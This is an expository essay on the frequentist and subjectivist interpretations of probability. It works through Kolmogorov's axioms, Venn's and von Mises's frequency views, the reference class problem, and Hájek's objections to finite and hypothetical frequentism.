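# Frequentist and subjective interpretations of probability, and why the frequentist account is hard to make rigorous

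## What do frequentists and subjectivists mean by a probability?

An interpretation of probability is an account of what a statement such as "the probability of heads is one half" means. Nearly everyone calculates with probabilities by the same rules, but people disagree about what the numbers measure. Frequentists hold that a probability is how often something happens in a long run of trials. Subjectivists hold that it is how strongly a person believes that something will happen or has happened.

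In *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter (2024) asks readers for the probability that a coin shows heads when it has landed but is still covered by someone's hand. He expects most of them to hesitate before answering "50–50". Nothing random is left to happen, and the only remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing which side is up.

For a subjectivist, the answer is one half for anyone who has not looked and has no reason to favour either side. For someone who has looked, it is 1 or 0. Neither person is mistaken, because each number describes that person's beliefs, not the coin. Such a number is usually called a *credence*, a person's degree of belief in a statement on a scale from 0 to 1. Credences depend on what people take for granted. Spiegelhalter sometimes uses a two-headed coin to show an audience that even their first answer of one half depended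 on trusting him.

A frequentist uses "one half" to describe a long run of tosses like this one, in which the *relative frequency* of heads (the number of heads divided by the number of tosses) comes to about one half. This is a fact about the run and not about the coin under the hand, which either shows heads or does not. It is not a fact about any other single toss either, including one that is about to happen. Richard von Mises, a central proponent of the frequency view, wrote that the phrase "probability of death" "has no meaning at all for us" when it refers to a single person (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, 2002).

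Many writers use "probability" in both senses. They distinguish aleatory probability, which belongs to processes in the world such as throws of dice, from epistemic probability, which belongs to what someone knows or believes. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, describes this division as a common view in both statistics and philosophy, and argues against it. The dispute is over whether one of the two notions can serve the purposes of both, and whether the other exists at all.

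### The rules both sides share

The standard rules come from Kolmogorov (1950), in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, the English edition of a German monograph of 1933. They start from a set Ω of all possible outcomes. For one throw of a die, Ω is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. An event is a set of outcomes, so "even" is {2, 4, 6}. A function P gives each event a number, its probability, and P has to meet three conditions:

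- No probability is negative: P(A) ≥ 0. A seven on an ordinary die gets 0, and nothing gets less.
- The set of all outcomes has probability 1: P(Ω) = 1. The die is certain to show one of its six faces.
- If two events cannot happen together, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities: P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A ∩ B is empty. With a fair die, "1 or 2" has probability 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3.

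When two events overlap, we add their probabilities and subtract the probability of the overlap. "Odd or less than 4" has probability 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, because the outcomes 1 and 3 would otherwise count twice.

Kolmogorov added a further axiom for infinite collections of events. Its usual modern form, *countable additivity*, extends the addition rule to an endless list of events, no two of which can happen together. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, the probability of stopping at the first toss is 1/2, at the second 1/4, at the third 1/8 and so on, and these add up to 1. Kolmogorov thought it "almost impossible" to explain the axiom's empirical meaning, since nobody observes infinitely many events, but he adopted it because researchers had found it expedient. The limits of relative frequencies can violate the axiom, and Bruno de Finetti, an uncompromising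 subjectivist, rejected it.

The *conditional probability* of an event A given an event B is P(A | B) = P(A ∩ B) / P(B), provided P(B) is greater than 0. The probability that a fair die shows 1, given that it shows an odd number, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

*Bayes' theorem* follows from that definition and lets us calculate P(H | E) from P(E | H): P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). Suppose a box holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin, and someone draws a coin without looking, tosses it and gets heads. The probability that the coin is two-headed is (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3.

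Two events are *independent* when P(A ∩ B) = P(A) × P(B), as when two tosses of a fair coin both land heads with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Three events can be independent in pairs without being independent as a group. For two tosses of the coin, let A be "heads first", B "heads second" and C "both tosses the same". Each has probability 1/2, and any two of them occur together with probability 1/4, as independence requires. But all three also occur together with probability 1/4, where independence would require 1/8. Kolmogorov gives an abstract version of this example and credits it to S. N. Bernstein.

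Kolmogorov wrote that independence gave probability theory its "peculiar stamp" within mathematics. He also thought that one of the most important problems in the philosophy of the natural sciences was to state when real events may be treated as independent, but he did not address it in his book. Frequentists have a harder time setting this problem aside, because the long run they appeal to is normally a run of independent trials.

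### What the rules leave open

Kolmogorov meant his theory to stand on its own, like geometry. The proofs don't depend on what the outcomes represent, and the axioms admit an unlimited number of concrete interpretations, some of which have nothing to do with chance. For example, if a cake is cut up and P is each piece's share of the total weight, all the axioms hold. The axioms also determine few probabilities. A die that shows six with probability 1/2 and every other face with probability 1/10 satisfies them, and so does a fair die.

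Frequentists and subjectivists use the same axiomatic definition of probability but interpret it differently, as Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) note in *The Bayesian Way*, an introduction to Bayesian statistics. Both calculate the probability of at least one six in four throws of a fair die as 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 0.518. A frequentist interprets this as a prediction that, over a great many sets of four throws, about 52 in 100 will contain a six. A subjectivist interprets it as a requirement on a person's credences. Anyone who gives each face a credence of 1/6 and regards the throws as independent ought to have a credence of about 0.518 in at least one six, even if the die will be thrown four times and never again.

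Kolmogorov leaned towards frequencies when he explained where his axioms came from. If an event occurs m times in n trials, the ratio m/n is never negative. If the event must occur, m equals n and the ratio is 1. If two events exclude each other, the number of trials in which either occurs is the sum of their separate counts, so the ratios add too. He took much of this link between the axioms and experiment from von Mises, and declined to enter into the "deep philosophical dissertations" on it.

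One can also stop at the axioms. On the formalist view, as *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) describes it, probability is only a notation within an axiomatic structure. In *Why probability probably doesn't exist* (2025), a reply to Spiegelhalter, Andrew Gelman takes the related view that probabilities are no more fictitious than straight lines or angles, which also belong to models and only approximately fit the ground. That seems right about the mathematics, but it does not settle the dispute. A surveyor knows what to measure to check an angle, while frequentists and subjectivists disagree about what one would measure to check a probability.

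### The two families and their neighbours

In the simplest frequentist view, *finite frequentism*, a probability is the relative frequency of an outcome in an actual, finite group of cases, called the *reference class*. John Venn held this view in 1876, when he wrote of the proportion of male and female births that "probability is nothing but that proportion". In an example from Höltgen, Angelina Jolie's doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, a number that presumably came from records of women with a particular genetic mutation. For a finite frequentist, the 87% describes those women as a group.

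*Hypothetical frequentism* replaces the actual group with an imagined one. It defines a probability as the limit that the relative frequency would approach if the trials went on forever. Von Mises and Hans Reichenbach are its best-known defenders, and most attempts to make the frequency view exact are of this kind. In *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics*, the physicist Caticha (2008) says that such an attempt has to explain what "random" means, why the trials do not all turn out the same way if they really are identical, and how many trials are needed. He doubts that the answers are worth the trouble, and suggests that the frequentist interpretation is "most useful when left a bit vague".

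Subjectivists often measure a credence by the price at which a person would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on the event. They disagree about which credences to allow. *Unconstrained* subjectivism accepts whatever credences people happen to have. Hardly any subjectivists hold this view, because psychologists have found that people break the rules of probability regularly and badly. The orthodox position, in the style of de Finetti, is that credences must be *coherent*, meaning that they obey the axioms of probability. It also requires people to learn by conditionalization, so a person who becomes certain of E, and of nothing more, should adopt the credences they previously had conditional on E. Within these rules, two people with the same evidence can disagree to any extent and both be rational.

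De Finetti's best-known sentence, "probability does not exist", belongs to this position. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, points to the line that follows it, where de Finetti rejects the belief in objective probabilities. Readers often take the sentence as a rejection of probability altogether, but de Finetti accepted that credences exist. Costa also separates this view from Spiegelhalter's milder conclusion that it is often useful to act as if probability existed. For de Finetti, anyone who wants to avoid incoherence must follow the rules of probability, whether or not they are useful.

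*Objective Bayesians*, such as the physicist E. T. Jaynes, hold that credences should be coherent and also that the evidence largely or wholly determines what they should be. Their probabilities are still degrees of belief, not features of the coin, but they are called objective because two people with the same information should, ideally, arrive at the same number. One obvious rule for finding that number, spreading credence evenly over the possibilities when nothing favours one over another, can give different answers depending on how the possibilities are described. Suppose we know only that a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If we spread credence evenly over side length, our credence that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2. If we spread it evenly over the area of a face, our credence in the same event is 1/4, and if we spread it evenly over volume, it is 1/8.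 Jaynes answered that people with the same knowledge must assign the same probabilities to equivalent versions of a problem. This requirement singles out one answer in some cases but not in others.

Besides these two families, there are three older or rival views. On the *classical* view of Pierre-Simon Laplace, a probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the total number of equally possible cases. On the *logical* view, which Rudolf Carnap worked out in most detail, it is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, whatever anyone believes. On the *propensity* view, it is a physical tendency of a set-up, such as a coin and the device that tosses it, to produce a certain outcome.

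Höltgen himself proposes that every probability is the output of a prediction method: someone picks out a few features of a situation and turns them into a number. Even the odds at a roulette table depend on what the predictor leaves out, as Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon showed in the 1960s when they built a device that predicted the wheel better and used it in casinos. On his account, such numbers are useful because their sum over a set of predictions matches the number of events that occur. For example, if 100 events each have a prediction of 0.6, about 60 of them occur.

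### An interpretation is not a method

"Frequentist" and "Bayesian" also name two sets of statistical tools, so arguments about the tools are easily mistaken for arguments about what probability means. Frequentist statistics includes significance tests and confidence intervals. Bayesian statistics starts with the probabilities of the hypotheses before the data are considered (the *prior*) and uses Bayes' theorem to calculate their probabilities given the data (the *posterior*). Hennig (2020) insists in *Frequentism-as-model* that neither set of tools is itself an interpretation of probability. Statisticians usually justify tests and confidence intervals by a frequentist interpretation, but a person can hold that interpretation without using them, and priors and posteriors need not represent anyone's beliefs.

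A frequentist can accept Bayes' theorem for the box with two coins, because the probability it gives is a frequency. If we repeat the draw and the toss 400 times, about 200 draws produce the two-headed coin and 200 heads, and the other 200 produce the fair coin and about 100 heads. So about 200 of the 300 heads come from the two-headed coin, which is the 2/3 that Bayes' theorem gave, and the calculation doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A frequentist objects only when the hypothesis is not the result of a repeatable draw, because then there is no frequency to count. Caticha's examples are the existence of life on Mars and the proposition that a certain digit of π is a 7.

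*Interpretations of "probability"*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, encourages subjectivists to use frequentist tools wherever those work best. It also describes a frequentist who, in the summer of 2016, would have accepted a bet on Hillary Clinton at generous odds but would have kept that sort of reasoning out of scientific journals. Hennig sees no harm in changing interpretations from one problem to the next. A statistician might be a frequentist about a randomised drug trial and treat the probability that an accused person is the murderer as a matter of evidence. But Hennig objects to a single analysis in which nobody can tell which meaning applies, because its results then have no meaning.

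### Three tests of an interpretation

Philosophers commonly judge these views by three criteria that Wesley Salmon proposed in 1966. A view meets the criterion of *admissibility* if the axioms of probability are true when "probability" has the meaning it proposes. Unconstrained credences fail this test, since people's actual degrees of belief need not satisfy the axioms. The test is not absolute, because there are several systems of axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry would welcome a view that failed to satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms but did very well on the other two criteria.

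*Ascertainability* requires that there be a way, at least in principle, to find out what the probabilities are. An interpretation that defines probability as a proportion of a finite group meets this requirement easily, because the cases can be counted. Spiegelhalter's complaint about weather forecasts concerns this requirement: we can measure the temperature and compare it with the forecast, but no instrument measures whether the chance of rain was really 70 percent.

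*Applicability* is the requirement that probabilities, under a given interpretation, can serve as what Bishop Butler called "the very guide of life". It rules out the interpretation that gives every true statement probability 1 and every false one 0, which satisfies all the axioms but is useless to anyone who does not already know the truth. A good interpretation should also make clear why more probable events tend to happen more often, why people should be more confident of them, and how probabilities enter into decisions and science. Subjectivists can easily explain why people act on their own credences, but they have to explain why those credences should be a good guide to what happens. Frequentists start from what happens, and have to explain how a fact about a long run bears on someone who must bet once on the coin under the hand.

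## Can a probability be the frequency actually observed?

In *The Logic of Chance*, John Venn used examples from birth and death records as well as coins. The records of his time had about 106 boys for every 100 girls, so on his account the probability that a newborn child was a boy was 106/206, or about 0.515. Laplace had written that such regularities are only "the development" of the probabilities of the single events. Venn thought this was a pretentious way of restating the proportion. Presumably something in the parents' bodies or circumstances causes the surplus of boys. Those causes would explain the count, and Venn saw no need for an "objective probability" between the causes and the count.

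*Finite Frequency Theories of Probability* (2013), a set of lecture slides, defines probability as P(A) = |A| / |Ω|, where Ω is a finite group of individuals, A is the set of those with some property, and the bars stand for the number of members. If 30 men in a group of 1,000 have lung cancer, the probability of lung cancer in that group is 0.03. Conditional probabilities are proportions too. If 400 of the men smoke and 24 of the smokers have lung cancer, the probability of cancer given smoking is 24/400, or 0.06, and the ratio formula gives the same result (0.024 divided by 0.4). The axioms for finite collections of events hold automatically, for the reasons Kolmogorov gave, so there is no need to argue that anyone *ought* to obey them.

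The probability depends on which group we count. If a firm polls 1,000 voters in a country of 30 million and takes the probability of voting for the government to be the proportion in its sample, the probability will change with every interview. The proportion among all voters is a more sensible choice, but the firm doesn't know it. Finite frequencies are easy to count once the sequence is complete, but Reichenbach pointed out in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability* that people want to know them earlier, so that they can predict the rest of the sequence. They count an initial part and assume that the remainder will be similar. This is an inductive inference, and a finite sequence requires it just as an infinite one does.

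### Hájek's objections

*“Mises redux” — Redux* (Hájek, 1996) gives fifteen arguments against finite frequentism, several of which involve only a coin. Suppose someone tosses a coin once and then melts it down. The relative frequency of heads is 1 or 0, so under finite frequentism the probability of heads was also 1 or 0, however symmetrical the coin was. A coin that nobody ever tosses has no probability of heads on this view, although it has a diameter whether or not anyone measures it.

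The usual reply, which von Mises gave about single deaths, is that only a whole class of trials has a probability, as the philosopher Broad (1937) explained in describing his theory. This rules out probabilities for single events such as elections, though people seem to mean something when they call one result more probable than another. The reply also requires a rule for how many trials make a class. Two tosses are hardly better than one, because the only possible frequencies are 0, 1/2 and 1. And anyone can describe a run of 1,000 tosses as one trial of the experiment "toss the coin 1,000 times". The exact sequence that came up then has a frequency of 1/1, so its probability is 1, whereas the ordinary calculation for a fair coin gives it a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

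If a probability is the frequency actually observed, a coin tossed 1,001 times in total can't be fair. The closest it can come is 500 or 501 heads, a frequency of about 0.4995 or 0.5005. If its owner had stopped after 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the same coin would have been fair.

Some probabilities in physics cannot equal any finite relative frequency. Suppose that a radioactive atom has a probability of 1/2 of surviving for an hour and that, according to the standard law of decay, its chance of surviving any further period does not depend on its age. If s is the probability that it survives half an hour, then s × s = 1/2, so s is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. This number is irrational, meaning that it is not a ratio of two whole numbers, whereas every finite relative frequency is such a ratio.

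Exact independence is also rare. In a group of 101 people, two traits can be independent only if everyone or no one has one of them, but a group of 102 has no such restriction. Suppose that, among the 101, a people have one trait, b have the other and k have both. Independence requires 101 × k = a × b. Since 101 is prime, it must divide a or b, and since neither is larger than 101, one of them must be 0 or 101.

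Frequentists answer that measured values are always approximate. No laboratory measurement can distinguish 0.7071067812 from 1/√2, and nobody rejects a coin as unfair because its observed frequency of heads is 0.4995. This is a fair point about measurement, but finite frequentists define the probability as the observed frequency, so the frequency can't be an approximation of it.

Reichenbach had a better version of the reply. Geometers reason about lines without width, though no physical object has such lines, and one could replace their theory with a clumsier one about narrow strips. He thought mathematicians could likewise construct a calculus for finite sequences, in which the basic theorems would hold exactly and those about the order of outcomes only roughly. He kept to infinite sequences because they are much simpler. A finite frequentist who accepts this argument can keep 1/√2 in the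 equations as a convenient substitute for some unwieldy fraction, but then the law of decay, taken literally, is slightly false for every kind of atom.

The objection about unrepresentative runs is probably the most damaging. By the usual calculation, a fair coin tossed ten times has a probability of 252/1,024, or about 25%, of landing heads exactly five times, and about 1% of landing heads exactly nine times. But if probability is defined as the observed frequency and the coin is only ever tossed those ten times, a fair coin cannot land heads nine times, because any coin that does so has a probability of heads of 0.9. Longer runs do not remove the difficulty. They bring the frequency closer to 1/2 but make an exact match rarer, and the probability of exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses is only about 2.5%.

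A frequentist can respond by pooling this coin's tosses with those of all similar coins. Nine heads in ten then counts as luck, because the frequency of heads across the billions of tosses in the class is very close to 1/2. But on this account, this coin's probability of heads depends mostly on what happened to other coins. The frequency in the whole class also still can't differ from the probability by luck, since the probability is defined as that frequency.

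For games of chance, such as coin tossing, Venn replaced observed counts with an ideal series, in which the conditions never change and the results can stray from the average without any finite limit. This was already close to hypothetical frequentism. He treated social statistics, such as births, differently. Their conditions change over time, so a statistician who goes on collecting figures for too long does harm, because the old ones describe circumstances that no longer exist.

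### One person, many death rates

Pooling requires a decision about which cases are alike, and this is much harder with people than with coins. Venn gave the example of John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. In Venn's invented statistics, 98 in 100 men aged thirty live another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. These figures can all be true at once. Venn saw no logical ground for choosing among them, since every individual has an indefinite number of attributes and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Philosophers now call this the *reference class problem*.

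Venn thought the choice of reference class was fairly harmless when the classes lie one inside another. Smith is also an animal, and perhaps ninety-nine animals in a hundred die within a year, but no one would use that figure to set his insurance premium. Members of a narrower class resemble Smith more closely, but there are fewer of them, so Venn advised widening the class only as long as the gain in numbers outweighs the loss in resemblance.

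Reichenbach arrived at much the same rule. *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes his discussion of a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis, in which he recommends "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics". Narrowing the class can make predictions more accurate. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients die. Someone who knows only this figure will predict each patient's fate correctly about half the time. If 400 of the 500 patients with a certain complication die, but only 100 of the 500 without it, then predicting death for everyone with the complication and survival for everyone else gives 800 correct predictions.

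Reichenbach used this kind of reasoning to give single cases a probability of a sort. If a die shows something other than a six in 5/6 of its throws, someone who always bets against the six will win 5/6 of the bets. So it makes sense to act as if the statement "this throw will not be a six" were true. He called such a statement a *posit*, and the frequency behind it the posit's *weight*. Strictly speaking, the single throw has no probability, and the 5/6 is a "fictitious" property that we transfer to it from the class of throws.

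The word "reliable" in his rule is awkward for a finite frequentist. Suppose a narrow class has 100 members and two of them died last year. If a probability is an actual frequency, the probability of death in that class was exactly 0.02, and that figure is reliable. People distrust such a figure because they suspect it could easily have been 0 or 0.04, which means they think the frequency and the probability can differ.

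The rule also fails when neither class lies inside the other. In another of Venn's examples, nine in ten English people are harmed by living in Madeira, nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis) benefit from it, and John Smith is a consumptive Englishman. Suppose Madeira has 10,000 English residents and 1,000 consumptives, 100 people are both, and everyone either benefits or suffers. All 100 might benefit, along with 900 of the other English residents and 800 of the other consumptives. Or all 100 might suffer, while 1,000 of the other English residents and all 900 of the other consumptives benefit. Venn's two statistics are true in both cases. Reichenbach thought the only solution was to collect figures on the overlap. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* argues against him that we can often draw a reasonable and informative conclusion without them. Even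 if that is right, the conclusion only advises us what to believe, and the frequency in the overlap remains unknown.

Von Mises rejected the search for the right class. Yap's *Why Read “Probability, Statistics and Truth” by Richard von Mises Now* retells von Mises's example of Mr. X, a man of forty who belongs to a group of insured men. A fraction of 0.011 of that group died in their forty-first year. If we add women to the group or keep only the married men, the figure may be very different. Von Mises wrote that the narrowing has no end until only Mr. X is left, and then the frequency is 0 or 1 and nobody knows which until the year is over. He concluded that it was "utter nonsense" to say that Mr. X himself had a 0.011 probability of dying.

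Yap thinks that von Mises was right and that teachers should say so. A doctor who tells a patient "you have a 60% probability of developing diabetes in five years" should explain which group the number comes from. This advice is good and consistent, but Mr. X may accept it and still have to decide what to pay for life insurance. The insurer's decision is easier because it deals with the whole class. Venn noted that an insurance office could use either of the Madeira statistics to set Smith's premium and come out right in the long run.

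Large numbers of cases can also settle some disagreements. If one actuary gives each of 1,000 people a 0.3 probability of dying and another gives each of them 0.5, the number of deaths will be strong evidence against at least one of the actuaries. Mr. X's death or survival alone would be compatible with both probabilities.

### Does the subjectivist escape?

In 2007 Hájek argued that every interpretation of probability that can guide action has a version of the reference class problem, not just frequentism. Anyone who holds the propensity view has to specify which set-up has the tendency. A coin and a tossing machine may tend to give heads half the time, while the same coin and machine at one exact speed and height nearly always give heads. A logical probability depends on which evidence one includes, and a classical probability depends on how one divides up the possibilities, as in the cube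 factory example. De Finetti's subjectivism avoids the problem because it allows any coherent credences, but it therefore gives Mr. X no guidance on how confident he should be of surviving the year. Hájek called accounts of this sort "no-theory theories" because they leave unclear why anyone should be guided by such probabilities.

A subjectivist can object that Mr. X doesn't have to choose between classes, because his credence should be conditional on everything he knows. This objection has some force. If he knows that he smokes, he can't ignore that fact and use the figure for forty-year-olds in general, whereas the definition of a finite frequency doesn't rule this out.

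But conditioning on all of Mr. X's traits doesn't give a number, because no table covers the people who share them all. He has to judge which traits matter. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, Hájek compares this to a difficulty in Carnap's logical theory. Intuitively, the right class is the one based on all the evidence relevant to a person's lifespan, but it is unclear how to decide what is relevant without appealing to probabilities.

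The Madeira example shows how much depends on that judgement. Suppose a subjectivist also knows that half of all newcomers to the island benefit, and assumes that being English and being consumptive are independent both among those who benefit and among those who suffer. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that Smith will benefit are then the product of the odds for the two groups (1 to 9 for the English, 9 to 1 for consumptives) divided by the odds for newcomers in general. This gives odds of 1 to 1, or a credence of 0.5. If only a fifth of newcomers benefit, the general odds are 1 to 4, so Smith's odds become 4 to 1 and the credence rises to 0.8. The lower general rate raises the credence because it makes the consumptives' success more remarkable and the misfortune of the English less so.

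None of the statistics supports the assumption of independence, though. Someone who thinks that only the state of Smith's lungs matters will have a credence of 0.9 and be just as coherent. Venn would also have based the probability on Smith's lungs, and admitted that this meant using knowledge from outside the two tables. So the subjectivist always reaches an answer, even where Reichenbach would have asked for more data, but another coherent person with the same evidence can reach a different one. Objective Bayesians want the evidence to determine the answer, so they face the full problem of saying which frequencies should count.

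Hájek's own remedy was to treat conditional probability as the basic notion. Mr. X's death has one probability given that he is an insured man of forty and another given that he is also married, and neither is more real than the other. Reichenbach had already treated probability as a relation between two classes. This answers the question of what the probability is, but Hájek conceded that Mr. X still has to choose which one to act on. Kim (2012), in *준거집합 문제와 자격의 문제*, a paper in Korean, agrees that probabilities are relative to a class but denies that this is a reason to give up the usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio. Kim seems right about finite frequencies, since the frequency of 24 cancer cases among 400 smokers is relative to a class and still fits the ratio definition.

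Kim also argues that a list of members does not identify a reference class. If a description identifies it instead, the narrowest class may still be useful. "Insured men of forty with Mr. X's medical history" may fit only Mr. X, but it could have fitted others, and we can ask how many of them would have died. A finite frequentist cannot appeal to those men, because they do not exist and cannot be counted.

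## Does it help to imagine the trials going on for ever?

Hypothetical frequentists define a probability as the limit of a relative frequency in an endless series of trials, which can include people and tosses that never exist. This answers several objections to finite frequentism. A fair coin can land heads nine times in ten, because those ten tosses are only the start of the series. Probabilities can also be irrational. Suppose the number of survivors among the first n radioactive atoms is always n/√2, rounded down, so that 7 of the first 10 survive, 70 of the first 100, and 707 of the first 1,000. Each frequency is a ratio of whole numbers, but the limit is 1/√2.

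If n(A) is the number of times that A occurs in the first n trials, "the relative frequency of A has the limit p" means:

For every ε > 0 there is an N such that, for every n > N, |n(A)/n − p| < ε.

Here ε is any positive tolerance, however small, and N is a point in the series after which the frequency always stays within ε of p. If a coin alternates forever between heads and tails, starting with heads, the frequency of heads is exactly 1/2 after an even number of tosses and too high by 1/(2n) after an odd number n. N = 50 is late enough for a tolerance of 0.01, and N = 500 is late enough for 0.001.

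"For every ε" rules out a frequency that stays near p without getting ever closer. "There is an N" comes after the choice of ε, so a smaller tolerance may require a larger N. If a single N had to work for all tolerances, the frequency would have to equal p exactly after trial N. "For every n > N" means the frequency has to stay close to p, not just pass through it. The definition sets no upper bound on N. We can calculate N for the alternating coin because we know its rule, but we have no such rule for an ordinary coin.

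### What follows from the definition

No finite number of trials has any effect on the limit. If a coin lands tails a million times and then alternates forever, the frequency of heads is 0.4995 after a billion tosses and its limit is 1/2. If the coin instead keeps landing tails after the first million tosses, the limit is 0. Reichenbach pointed out that people also have to predict the rest of a finite sequence from its beginning, but this is only a partial defence of using limits. In a series of 1,000 tosses, if 450 of the first 900 are heads, the final frequency of heads must be between 0.45 and 0.55, whereas the first 900 tosses of an endless series don't restrict its limit at all.

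The limit also depends on the order of the results. Suppose we list the alternating coin's tosses again, but with the first two heads, then the first tail, then the next two heads, then the next tail, and so on. Every toss appears in the new list exactly once, since neither heads nor tails ever run out. The new list repeats heads, heads, tails, so the limiting frequency of heads is 2/3 instead of 1/2. Reordering a finite group of tosses cannot change the overall frequency. With 500 heads and 500 tails, the heads run out after 250 rounds, and the 250 tails left over bring the frequency back to 1/2.

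This is one of fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism that Hájek published in 2009 and that Steeger (2022) restates and answers in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*. The obvious reply is that tosses have a natural order in time. Hájek imagines someone tossing a coin on a train that shuttles back and forth. The results in order of time are heads, heads, tails, repeated forever, but from west to east they alternate between heads and tails. Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, answers that a frequency belongs to a real series of experiments, which follow one another in time.

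That seems reasonable for coins. But von Mises also intended his theory for large numbers of similar things that exist at the same time, such as the molecules of a gas, which have no order in time. Vervoort also allows results drawn at random from the series. But a random draw normally gives every result the same probability of selection, and the limit was supposed to define probability.

Limiting frequencies obey the addition rule for any finite number of events, because the counts add up at every stage, but countable additivity can fail. Suppose a machine prints 1, 2, 3 and so on for ever. Each number appears only once, so its frequency tends to 0, and the limits for all the numbers add up to 0. But the machine prints some whole number every time, so the limiting frequency of that event is 1.

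Two events can also each have a limiting frequency when their joint occurrence has none. Suppose one coin alternates between heads and tails forever. A second coin shows the same face as the first for 2 tosses, the opposite face for the next 20, the same face for the next 220, and so on, with each stretch ten times as long as everything before it. The frequency of heads tends to 1/2 for each coin. But "both heads" happens on half the tosses in the matching stretches and never in the others, so its frequency swings forever between about 0.04 and 0.46. In Kolmogorov's theory, however, if A and B have probabilities, then "A and B" must have one too.

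Steeger deals with this by considering only sequences in which all the relevant events have limiting frequencies. Abraham Wald proved in 1938 that such sequences exist for any assignment of probabilities that obeys the finite addition rule, provided the events can be put in a list, even an endless one. Frequentists who want countable additivity can add it as a further condition. This restriction answers the mathematical complaint, but it doesn't show that a real coin tossed forever would produce one of these sequences.

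### What would the coin have done?

Jeffrey (1977), in *Mises redux*, objected that random processes do not go on forever, and called von Mises's use of the endless sequence a "metaphysical conceit". If someone tosses a coin nine times and then melts it down, asking how the tenth toss would have landed was, for Jeffrey, like asking for the mass of the tenth planet when astronomers counted only nine. Hájek thinks the coin is the worse case, because a tenth planet would at least have had a definite mass, but if there were already a fact about how the coin would land, the toss would not be a matter of chance.

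Hájek also finds the imagined worlds bizarre. An endless series of tosses requires a coin that lasts for ever, and an endless series of radium atoms requires infinite matter, whereas the actual universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

A frequentist might say that only the limit matters, and that the coin could have produced many different endless runs, all with the limit 1/2. Hájek denies this too, arguing that a fair coin could land heads forever. It could also produce one head and one tail, then two of each, then four of each, and so on, so that the frequency of heads would keep swinging between 1/2 and 2/3. Dismissing such runs because they have probability zero would use probability to define probability.

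Describing the imagined tosses more exactly does not help. *Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson, 2023) points out that truly identical conditions would give the same result every time if the world is deterministic. So the conditions have to vary a little, but only in ways that let the frequency converge, and it is hard to specify those ways without mentioning the frequency.

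### Idealisation and approximation

In a 1940 address, von Mises based his theory on infinite sequences of experiments but presented it as a description of observable facts. He did not intend the infinite sequence as a prediction that a coin would be tossed for ever. According to the reading notes *von Mises* (2014), he compared a probability to the velocity of a molecule, and the law of large numbers to the conservation of energy.

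Velocity is a good test of the analogy because instantaneous velocity is also a limit, the value that average velocity approaches as the time interval shrinks. Hájek thinks we can know this limit well enough, but not the limit of a frequency. Steeger sees no relevant difference, since real observers only measure finite distances over finite times.

I think Hájek is right about this.

 

If a car can't accelerate or brake at more than 10 metres per second per second, its average velocity over a hundredth of a second is within 0.05 metres per second of its velocity at the start of that interval. Facts about engines and tyres limit this error, but nothing similar limits the gap between the frequency of heads in the first thousand tosses and the limiting frequency. The frequentist can say at most that a large gap is improbable, which relies on the concept they are trying to define.

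The analogy also works better for some series than for others. Broad thought we might legitimately extrapolate to infinity and limits from throws of a die, but hardly from von Mises's own example, figures on how many people of forty survive to their next birthday.

Steeger gives up the endless run as a model and keeps only the limiting value. This relies on the philosopher John Norton's distinction between an idealisation, which is a separate system, real or fictitious, that resembles the one we care about, and an approximation, which is an inexact description of the system we care about. The ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is 3/r, where r is the radius. As r grows, the ratio approaches 0, which is a good approximation for very large spheres, even though there is no infinite sphere. If we stretch a sphere of radius 1 into an ever longer ellipsoid, the ratio approaches 3π/4,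 or about 2.36. The shape approaches an infinite cylinder, but so does an ever longer cylinder of radius 1, whose ratio approaches 2. We therefore can't use the infinite cylinder to find the ratio for a long ellipsoid, but we can approximate it with the limit of the ellipsoids' ratios.

Steeger defines the probability of an outcome in a finite reference class as its limiting frequency in a sequence chosen to represent the class, provided that this limit is within a user-set tolerance of the actual frequency. Many sequences would do equally well, so their order and individual results don't matter, and neither does how an immortal coin would land. With a tolerance of 0.05, 1/2 is a good probability for heads, but so is 0.5001, and Steeger chooses between them by convention.

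This avoids most of Hájek's objections to endless runs, but it brings back the objection that finite runs can be unrepresentative. With a tolerance of 0.05, a fair coin that is only ever tossed 1,000 times must land heads between 450 and 550 times, although the usual calculation gives a probability of about 1 in 700 that it won't. For a coin that is tossed only once, Steeger appeals to what would have happened in a large but finite number of tosses. That is less bizarre than an endless run, but Jeffrey's question about the tenth toss still applies.

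### Probability to a stated precision

Vervoort also thinks that frequentists don't need the infinite sequence, though he finds nothing wrong with von Mises's use of it. On his definition, an outcome has a probability, to within a precision δ, if its relative frequency settles to within δ of a constant over enough repetitions of the experiment under identical conditions. The probability is then the observed ratio. Like Steeger, he drops von Mises's requirement that the sequence also be random.

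Vervoort divides the conditions into the object under test, whatever sets it in motion and whatever registers the result. For a die throw, these are the die, the hand and the table. Glue on the table could change the frequencies, and so could a hand that always puts the die down with the one facing up. The probability therefore belongs to the whole arrangement, not just to the die.

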